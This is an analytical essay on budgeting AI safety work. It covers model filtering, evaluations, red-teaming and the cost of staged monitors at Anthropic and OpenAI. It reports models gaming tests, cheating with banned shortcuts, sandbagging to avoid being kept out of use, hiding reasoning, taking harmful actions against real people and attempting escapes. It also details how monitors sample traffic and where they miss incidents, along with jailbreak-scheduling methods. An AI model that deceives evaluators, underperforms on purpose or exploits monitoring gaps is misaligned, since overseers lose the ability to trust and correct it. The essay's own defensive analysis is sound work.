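H is often close to zero. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by their general test scores. Of the 324 open models it tracks, only 23 scored higher than every earlier open model. When the others were released, an open model that scored at least as high was already available. Making them tamper-resistant would achieve little unless they were unusually good in a dangerous field or small enough to run on ordinary computers.

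The share prevented, f, is the hardest to estimate, and it depends heavily on the most capable attacker willing to share a retrained model.

A hypothetical developer is about to publish an unusually capable model whose training run costs $100 million. Filtering for dangerous biology therefore adds about $0.8 million in compute, and staff time brings the total to $2 million. Without protection, the model would add $20 million of expected biological harm a month until an equally capable unprotected model appears four months later, so H is $80 million. If filtering prevents 30% of that, it avoids $24 million of expected harm. Preventing 2.5% would be enough to cover its cost.

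Now suppose a closed developer has the same model and faces a 5% chance of theft during those four months. On average, a theft would happen halfway through, leaving two months of added harm, or $40 million. The developer could spend $2 million on filtering, or it could spend the same amount on better weight security, such as stricter access controls, and halve the chance of theft. Stolen weights would also allow $100 million of harm in other fields, which a biology filter wouldn't reduce.

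| | Open developer, filtering | Closed developer, filtering | Closed developer, weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that outsiders get the weights | 100% | 5% | 5% before the spending |
| Added harm if they do | $80 million | $40 million | $140 million |
| Share prevented | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented | $24 million | $0.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Cost | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

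The closed developer should buy weight security to protect against theft. Filtering would be worth its cost only if the chance of theft were above 17%. Security also protects the company's business, so the safety budget may not have to cover its full cost.

However, filtering can protect a closed developer against jailbreaks as well as weight theft, because a model that never learned something can't reveal it from memory when a user gets past its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering reduced the success of some prompt-based attacks. If jailbreaks would otherwise cause $10 million of biological harm, and filtering prevents 30% of that too, its total return rises to $3.6 million. The closed developer would then have reason to buy both. It could still give trusted customers the missing knowledge through a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

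### Does protection only buy time?

One objection is that protecting a model is pointless because an unprotected one will soon catch up. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) makes the related argument that progress in open models has made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos irrelevant.

The time available is short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability.

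The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

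These estimates apply most directly to a stolen frontier model, or to one that its developer publishes while it is still at the frontier. Most open developers are already behind the closed frontier, so they need to know how soon another open developer will match them, which could be within weeks.

In the invented open-weight case, filtering is worth funding whether the lag is three months or seven. It saves $18 million with the shorter lag and $42 million with the longer one, and it covers its cost in about ten days. If the model added only $1 million of harm a month, filtering would take almost seven months to pay for itself, which is longer than most estimates of the lag. The objection is therefore stronger for models that add less harm.

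The months gained are also more useful if defenders can act during that time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Delaying such abilities gives software companies time to speed up their updates. It is less clear how anyone would use four extra months to prepare for a biological attack.

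If every leading open developer filtered its models, the protection would outlast the release of an equally capable model, because that model would be filtered too. But a single exception is enough to end the protection. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI reports that GLM-5.2, then a leading open model from China, refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. An open developer whose model is no more capable than such an exception would do better to spend its $2 million on another measure.

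## Evaluations and red-teaming as purchases of information

Evaluations and red-teaming lower residual risk only through the decisions that follow, so counting the attacks they stop doesn't measure their return. Economists measure it as the value of information, which is the expected outcome of deciding with the information minus the expected outcome of deciding without it. A test has no value to a developer, however accurate it is, if the developer would make the same decision whatever the result.

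### What a perfect evaluation is worth

Suppose a developer will spend all of its remaining budget on either adversarial data or monitoring. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the main danger is attacks by users and a 40% chance that it is the model's own misconduct. How much harm each measure averts depends on which danger is the main one.

| Choice | If attacks are the main danger (60%) | If misconduct is the main danger (40%) | Expected harm averted |
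|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial data | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Whichever is better, known in advance | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

Without more information, the developer should choose adversarial data, which would avert an expected 6.4 units of harm. A perfect evaluation would raise that to 9.2, before subtracting its cost. If harm averted is proportional to spending, a developer that spends a share s of the money on the evaluation would avert an expected 9.2 × (1 − s) units. The evaluation is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about 30% of the money.

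Real evaluations make mistakes. Let m be the share of cases in which the evaluation misses serious misconduct, and f the share of the other cases in which it raises a false alarm. A miss costs 7 units, because the developer buys adversarial data when monitoring would have averted 8 instead of 1. A false alarm costs 8. Weighting these by 40% and 60%, the evaluation's gain is

gain = 2.8 × (1 − m) − 4.8 × f

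If both error rates are 20%, the gain is 1.28 units, and the evaluation is worth at most 17% of the remaining budget. The gain falls to zero when both rates reach about 37%. An evaluation with error rates of 40% is right more often than a coin toss, but this developer should buy adversarial data whatever the result.

The 30% figure also depends on how returns diminish. If harm averted grew with the square root of spending, a perfect evaluation would be worth up to 52% of the budget, because halving spending would reduce the harm averted by much less than half. But with such returns the developer would do better to fund both measures. The evaluation would then be worth about 31%, because splitting the money partly makes up for not knowing where it should go.

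### Results that can change a decision

Some developers have specified in advance which decisions depend on test results. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks that tie deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, and use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached those thresholds.

Under this framework, an evaluation is worth most when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model scores 60 on a test. If the last version scored 20 and no update has ever moved the score by more than five points, retesting after the next update will almost certainly not change the decision. The money is better spent testing a version that scored 57, probably with several repeated runs.

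A developer can also run evaluations before making an expensive commitment. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. If the small runs had shown a serious problem, the company could have changed its plans before paying for the large one. Getting that information meant delaying the large run, though an evaluation team's budget wouldn't include that delay.

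### What evaluations cost in compute

The best public cost figures are for tests of AI agents. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks, with each run testing one agent on one benchmark. Testing one agent on all eight cost a median of roughly $800.

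Evaluation costs vary widely. *EarlyEval* (2026) compares three frontier models on five software-engineering benchmarks. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, which has long tasks, cost more than $1,000 for two of the models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive one.

Long tasks cost more because an agent takes more steps and usually rereads everything so far at each one. If each step adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes n steps reads n(n + 1)/2 times that amount, so going from 20 steps to 200 multiplies the text it reads by about 96. AI companies usually charge less for text they have stored from the previous step, so the actual cost rises by a factor of between 10 and 96. Costs rise in the same way when a developer lets its agents work longer to avoid underestimating what they can do.

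Repeated runs multiply the cost again. Agents behave differently from run to run, so *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) ran each agent five times on 164 programming problems. Halving the remaining uncertainty from this variation would take 20 runs. A developer that tested 24 versions of a model five times each, at $2,200 a pass, would spend $264,000 on one benchmark. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but more than six times the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' whole study.

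A developer can spend less on evaluations by running fewer steps or fewer tasks. *EarlyEval* predicts from the first part of an attempt whether the agent will succeed, and stops the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced the number of steps while preserving the agents' success rates and rankings. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) mentions another approach, testing agents on a subset of tasks chosen to preserve their rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* warns that the leaderboard data cover only 13 to 38 agents per benchmark, which limits how reliably such a subset can be chosen.

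Both methods are more useful to a customer choosing an agent than to a developer checking for danger. A developer needs to know whether a model is above a threshold, and a ranking may not show this, because two models can keep their order when both have crossed it. Stopping early is also risky in a test for misconduct, because an agent may do nothing wrong until the last step.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* treats choosing an agent as a decision made with a limited testing budget. It recalculated costs from 58,197 records of agents attempting tasks because inconsistent accounting had distorted the published comparisons. A developer comparing the costs of its own evaluations should likewise count tokens, including cached ones, the same way for each.

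### What evaluations cost in people

People's time often costs more than compute in an evaluation. To interpret an agent's score, a developer may need a human baseline, which shows how well skilled people do on the same tasks. If 100 tasks take an expert eight hours each and experts cost $100 an hour, one attempt at each task costs $80,000, twice as much as Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 agent runs. Specialist grading adds to this cost, since 1,000 answers at 15 minutes each take 250 hours to grade.

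Outside scrutiny takes even more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of the evaluation company's staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. They would check whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. That is 24 person-months if all six work full time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the research organization's staff would judge how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception. The second project could be the better purchase if OpenAI relies on those evaluations for many later decisions.

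Dangerous tests need secure places to run. During a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and assigned several teams to the problem. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that, before resuming most of its testing, AISI tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs them.

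OpenAI also monitors evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It roughly estimates monitoring overhead at 20%, so a $10,000 evaluation would need about $2,000 more for monitoring, though the company notes that the share varies a lot between workloads.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Suppose the evaluation in the earlier example is perfect, except that a misbehaving model recognizes it half the time and then behaves well. The gain falls from 2.8 to 1.4, and the evaluation is worth at most 18% of the remaining budget instead of 30%. An alarm is still conclusive, but a clean result lowers the chance that misconduct is the main danger only from 40% to 25%.

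Training can make models recognize tests more often even when nobody intends it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, from one stage of capabilities training that included no alignment tests. The share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI has also seen a broader kind of reasoning, about how graders and overseers work, increase during more recent training runs.

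Chinese models have also learned to recognize safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months they went from almost never doing so to doing so nearly as often as US models.

Recognizing an evaluation doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the evaluation was testing.

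Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect. Stating the correct purpose substantially changed the success rate, and stating an incorrect purpose changed it in the opposite direction. A developer could therefore record a failure because the model had misunderstood the evaluation's purpose, and pay for a safeguard against behavior that is rarer in real use. Such a failure is a false alarm in the formula. If a fifth of the harmless cases produced false alarms and the evaluation still missed half of the serious cases, its gain would fall to 0.44 and it would be worth only about 6% of the budget.

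*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a change in the more familiar direction, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheating less when told it was being tested. The test was a honeypot, which offers the model a tempting chance to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The models were told what the test was for as well as that it was a test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

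Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A developer that had only the benchmark might conclude that misconduct had fallen by two thirds and move money elsewhere. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it is better evidence that such a mistake is possible than of how large the mistake would be.

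Cheating can also distort a test of ability. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports AISI's results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. Each model attempted 475 runs and took a shortcut that was banned or outside the task, such as searching the web for the answer, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of them. Counting a shortcut as a success overstates how well the model can do the task as set. When AISI later asked the models whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, so evaluators can't rely on asking. At ten minutes each, reading the logs of all 2,375 runs would take about 400 hours.

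Models can also understate their abilities on purpose. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model learned that a high score would have a consequence it didn't want, such as being kept out of use. The share of runs with misconduct rose from 1.7% late in capabilities training to 10.8% in the released version of o3. A developer that uses such scores to rule out a dangerous ability would wrongly clear a model that has the ability but hides it.

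It is getting harder to tell how often any of this happens. Researchers mostly detect recognition by reading the model's written reasoning. In another of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, on falsifying logs, reasoning about graders and overseers fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing such thoughts down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a weakening of several properties that let people follow what models are doing.

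### Tests that resemble real use

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes anonymized conversations with a recent model and has the new model respond in that model's place. Because the conversations are real, they look real and cover what customers ask. A developer can also use them to estimate how often a failure will occur after release, which isn't possible with a collection of hard cases.

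Only a developer has a steady supply of its own customers' conversations, so OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use public ones. Its researchers had five models each write a new final answer to roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five models, graded the answers for 19 kinds of bad behavior, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real use. They warn that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not trigger the same failures.

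Replaying chats is cheap because it needs no new scenarios and little human grading, but it is less useful for finding rare disasters. A sample of 100,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, so a developer has to construct a situation in which the failure is more likely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to make the model misbehave.

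### The price of a red-team finding

Red-teaming mainly requires skilled people's time. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's system, with up to $15,000 offered for a general jailbreak. One full prize would have come to $5 per hour of attacking. Prizes are inexpensive because attackers who fail aren't paid, but that also limits what a developer learns when nobody wins, since the best attackers may have decided that their time was worth more elsewhere.

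Better safeguards make each red-team finding more expensive. AISI reported in late 2025 that the time its experts needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a fortyfold increase. This is good evidence that the safeguards had improved, but it also means that the same red-team budget buys about a fortieth as many general jailbreaks. A developer that keeps the budget fixed after such an improvement should check whether another hour of red-teaming is still worth as much as spending the money on something else.

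The money to fix failures usually comes from the same budget as the money to find them. Suppose a failure costs 5 units to find and 15 to fix. A developer with 100 units can find and fix five failures by spending 25 on the search. If it spends 50 on the search, it finds ten but can afford to fix only three. The longer list is still useful if the failures differ greatly in severity and the developer fixes the worst ones, or if it shows that the model shouldn't be released.

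Automated red-teaming produces far more findings, but many are nearly identical. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a successful prompt only if its wording differs enough from earlier successes. It allows 10,000 generated prompts for each category of harm in each language, which would total 1.12 million across its 14 categories and eight languages, and it checks five answers to each prompt. It uses a small open model for these answers when the real target would be too expensive or would limit the number of requests.

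Prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness, so Hu and colleagues also count the topics that the successful prompts cover. With a fixed amount of compute, finding more successes conflicts with covering more topics, because a system that repeats a few reliable methods gets many successes on few topics. Hu and colleagues suggest covering as many categories as possible to discover risks, favoring variety to produce training data, and using prompts that resemble those of real users to estimate how often a product will fail. A developer should settle on the purpose before paying for the search, because many repetitive successes are of little use for any of the three.

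The largest automated campaigns can also test the systems around a model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company used its strongest models and a great deal of compute to look for weaknesses in the containment of its research systems, and found several.

### Which attempts to make first

When each attempt uses up part of the budget, the order of attacks matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) took a library of 30 known attacks and allowed five tries per harmful request. Strictly speaking, rerunning known attacks is evaluation rather than red-teaming, but red teams also have to choose which attacks to try first when they have more ideas than time.

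The simplest schedule ranked the attacks by their past success on other requests. Another started from the same record, updated it after every request, and occasionally tried less promising attacks in case their record was misleading. The most elaborate also used a language model to select attacks that suited the request. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, alone and with a separate detector that screens for harmful content. The tokens per success are calculated from the published averages and include the scheduler's tokens.

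| Schedule | Success in five tries, no detector | Tokens per success | Success in five tries, with detector | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | 77.0% | 4,590 | 19.0% | 70,100 |
| Past record, updated | 77.6% | 3,130 | 25.4% | 45,500 |
| Past record, updated, with a model's advice | 79.8% | 18,000 | 34.6% | 65,200 |

Without the detector, the elaborate schedule found barely more successes than the simplest one and used about four times as many tokens per success. With the detector, it found 82% more. The past record was less useful with the detector because the detector changed which attacks worked, and the attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten.

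Simple updating used the fewest tokens per success in both cases. However, about 90% of the scheduler's input was text the system had already stored. If stored tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the elaborate schedule's figure with the detector falls to the equivalent of roughly 38,000 new tokens per success, the lowest in that column. Changing the order of the requests also moved the elaborate schedule's success rate by only one percentage point, compared with seven for simple updating.

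The past record itself was valuable. When the researchers withheld it, the simplest schedule became a random order, and its success rate on GPT-5.2 without the detector fell from 77% to 19%. A developer should therefore keep the results of old tests, including failures, because they cost almost nothing to store and make the next round of testing cheaper. For a new defense, it should expect the old ranking to be partly wrong and budget for some new attempts.

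### When to stop searching

A red team that keeps finding the same failures is probably reaching the end of what it can find. Statisticians have a simple estimate for this, known as the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next attempt finds something new ≈ failures seen exactly once / attempts so far

If a team has made 2,000 attempts and has seen 12 different failures exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt will find a new failure is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The estimate treats each attempt in turn as if it were the next one and checks whether it found a failure that the other 1,999 did not. Only 12 attempts did, because any failure seen more than once also turned up in another attempt.

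If an attempt costs $50, finding the next new failure will cost about $50/0.006, or $8,300. The count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, so the cost might be anywhere from about $6,000 to $12,500. The team should stop when finding and fixing a failure averts less harm than the same money would elsewhere.

The estimate also depends on which failures the team counts as different. Suppose the team decides that the 12 are variations on four weaknesses, and that no other attempt exposed any of the four. Some of the four will then have come up more than once, and the estimated chance that the next attempt finds something new falls to 0.2% or less. The team should set the rule for merging failures before the search starts, because otherwise it could merge them afterward to make the search look as complete as it likes. It should also count severe failures separately. If only one of the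 12 would help someone cause mass casualties, the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new failure of that kind is 0.05%, which may still justify continuing, given the potential harm.

The calculation assumes that the team draws each attempt at random from the same large collection, which even a careful red team doesn't quite do. The estimate is too high if the team tries its best ideas first, and too low if its ideas improve as it learns from each attempt.

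Determined attackers depart much further from the assumption. They look for what the red team didn't try, change their approach when something fails, and copy anything that works for someone else. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defenses that had looked nearly perfect in fixed tests, so a low success rate for old attempts can be a poor guide to how well new methods will work. Next year, attackers will also have help from better AI models that didn't exist when the red team made its 2,000 attempts.

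Attackers no better than the red team could still succeed through persistence alone. If each attempt had the same 0.6% chance of finding something new, 500 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer facing thousands of attackers therefore has reason to stop paying this team when its success rate falls to 0.6% per attempt, but shouldn't take that rate as evidence that the model is safe.

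The money may then be better spent on a different kind of search. An automated search, for example, found attacks on Anthropic's two-stage classifier that the company's bounty program had missed. A developer can run the estimate separately for each team or method. Suppose a new group's first 200 attempts produce six new failures, each seen once. The estimated chance that its next attempt finds another new failure is 3%, five times the old team's, so the next hour should go to the new group.

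## The recurring cost of monitoring

A developer has to run a monitor for as long as anyone uses the model, whereas it can end a red-team exercise when new findings become too expensive. The cost of monitoring grows with use, so engineers try to make each check as cheap as possible. Their main method is to run a cheap check on everything and a more careful one on a small part of it.

### How a staged monitor works

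In a staged monitor, a cheap detector reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more capable model, the reviewer. The reviewer dismisses most of these cases and passes the rest to an investigator, an even more expensive model that might read a task's whole history. People see only the few cases that remain.

Engineers can tolerate many false alarms from the detector because each one leads only to a second look, not a refusal. They can therefore use a small, fairly crude detector and set it to flag anything slightly suspicious.

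If stage i costs c_i when it runs, and a share q_i of the traffic reaches it, the monitoring overhead is

h = c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃q₃ + …

Each cost is a share of the compute used for the monitored inference. In a hypothetical example, the detector forwards 5% of the traffic, and the reviewer forwards 1% of what it receives.

| Stage | Cost when it runs | Share of traffic reaching it | Contribution to overhead |
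|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Investigator | 2,000% | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Total | | | 3.1% |

The investigator uses 20 times as much compute as the original inference but adds only one percentage point to the overhead because it runs rarely. Running the reviewer on all traffic would add 40%, about 13 times the overhead of the whole staged system.

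The detector's accuracy affects the total much more than its own cost does. Doubling the detector's cost would raise the total only to 3.2%, while doubling the share of traffic it passes on, from 5% to 10%, would raise the total to 6.1%. A detector that cost ten times as much but passed on half as much traffic would lower the total to 2.5%.

The saving lowers the detection rate, because the later stages never see an attack that the detector misses. Suppose the detector and the reviewer would each catch 90% of attacks and their misses are independent. Together they catch 81%, while the reviewer would catch 90% if it read everything. The loss is smaller if the two tend to miss the same attacks.

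The formula also leaves out the time people spend reviewing conversations. If the developer handles 10 million conversations a week, 5,000 of them reach the investigator. If the investigator passes 2% of those to people, who spend half an hour on each, the work takes 50 hours a week. If it passes on 10%, the work takes 250 hours a week, or more than six full-time jobs, even though the compute overhead is still 3.1%.

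### Anthropic's first classifiers

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* ran two classifiers on all traffic, without stages, which helps explain the 23.7% overhead. One classifier checked the user's prompt. The other scored the answer as the model wrote it and stopped the model if the score passed a threshold. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

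In automated tests with attacks kept out of the training data, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real customer traffic. The 3,000 hours of human red-teaming tested an earlier prototype that refused many more harmless requests, so the results don't show how well the version with the 23.7% overhead would have withstood the same attackers.

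### The January 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues first tried staging with a detector that cost about a third as much as the classifier behind it and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. The formula gives the detector's share of the system's cost as 0.333/(0.333 + 0.1), or 77%, which matches the share they report.

This two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, which read every answer together with its question. But the updated classifier in the second stage used three times less compute on its own, so staging reduced compute by less than a further factor of two. Saving much more required a detector that used almost no compute.

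A linear probe takes numbers that the guarded model already calculates at each layer and combines them in a weighted sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to score an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which lets it give a harmless opening a low score even when the exchange turns dangerous later. They also averaged its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.

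In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. For those cases, the final score was weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. On a fixed set of past attacks, combining them worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Compute relative to the last-generation system | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of customer traffic refused |
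|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the last-generation classifiers, not of the guarded model's inference. If those classifiers had an overhead of 23.7%, as in the 2025 paper, the new system's overhead is about 0.83%. This conversion is rough because Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the models they guard. The company's 6% safety share excludes classifiers, so it wouldn't reflect the saving.

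Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The rate is about seven eighths lower than the 0.38% from 2025, which they use as their comparison, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% they list for the last-generation system. The two-stage system refused even fewer requests. At a 0.05% refusal rate, a developer with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, presumably almost all from honest users.

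Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The production system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, but with only one vulnerability found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all three older systems. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the production system is more robust, though it is strong evidence that it is cheaper.

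The probe also adds a small one-off cost for each model. It reads the internal activity of one particular model, so engineers have to train a new probe for every model they release.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

Anthropic's classifiers screen for information about a few kinds of weapons. OpenAI's internal monitor screens for misconduct by agents, which is probably more expensive to detect because it can take many more forms and may become clear only after a long series of actions.

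OpenAI's earlier system was simpler. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read the sessions of internal coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Reviewing finished sessions is easier because the monitor doesn't have to keep up with the agent, but any damage may already have happened by then.

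The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 checks every token while the agent is working, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after something concerning surfaces. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response: probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. The later stages rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which helps only if it reflects what the model is doing.

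OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all other inference in which Astra uses tools. Before the expansion, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July.

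The overhead of roughly 20% is a share of the compute used for the inference being monitored. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson says that the cost comes from internal research and that customers won't pay for it. OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 5% to the company's compute use if monitored inference made up a quarter of the total, and 1% if it made up a twentieth.

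Very different systems could have a 20% overhead under the formula. If its detector used almost no compute, OpenAI would reach 20% by giving a fifth of the traffic a second reading that uses as much compute as the original inference, or by giving 1% of the traffic an investigation that uses 20 times as much. In either case, halving the share of traffic that needs this second step would cut the overhead by about half. Engineers who want to lower the overhead should therefore start by finding out which stage accounts for most of it.

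People must also be available to respond to alarms at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position staffed continuously takes more than four people working 40 hours each. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. Staff on call can do other work between alarms, which lowers the cost, but the company needs the rota even if it monitors little traffic. Monitoring therefore has a minimum cost, like the measure that needed set-up work in the three-route example.

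A false alarm that staff can't resolve within 30 minutes may also stop a training run. In a hypothetical run using 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a six-hour pause would waste $120,000 of chip time unless other jobs could use it. The 20% doesn't include this cost.

### Why only 50 cases a week reach a person at Anthropic

Anthropic also monitors its own agents, mostly after they have acted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's 186-page document, reports that Anthropic limits the cost by sampling. One monitor, which reads only what the model writes, checks all the extended reasoning from common agent software. Another, which also reads the prompt, checks 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of everything else.

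Sampling reduces the cost of monitoring and the chance of catching a single incident by the same factor. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, even a perfect monitor would miss 499 out of 500 isolated incidents. An incident would have to happen about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of reading one of them. A developer can use such a small sample to estimate how common a behavior is, but can't rely on it to catch something rare and serious.

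According to the blog, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It had also built a classifier for its test environments that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

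According to the same summary, an automated second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for the company's AI control researchers, who work on keeping AI systems safe even if they misbehave. At an hour per case, reviewing them would take slightly more than one full-time job. Without the filter, if the monitors flagged 100,000 transcripts a week and people spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 16,700 hours a week, or more than 400 full-time jobs.

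At that volume the filter would replace hundreds of reviewers, but Anthropic has to trust that it keeps the right 50. People can check this by reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If they read 200 and found nothing serious, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 1,500 serious cases among 100,000 discards. To lower that limit to about 100, they would have to read 3,000 transcripts and find nothing serious, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. That is too much reading to do every week, but it might be worth doing whenever engineers replace the filter.

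Human reviewers can also slow monitoring down or misjudge cases. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which it trains its models) faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

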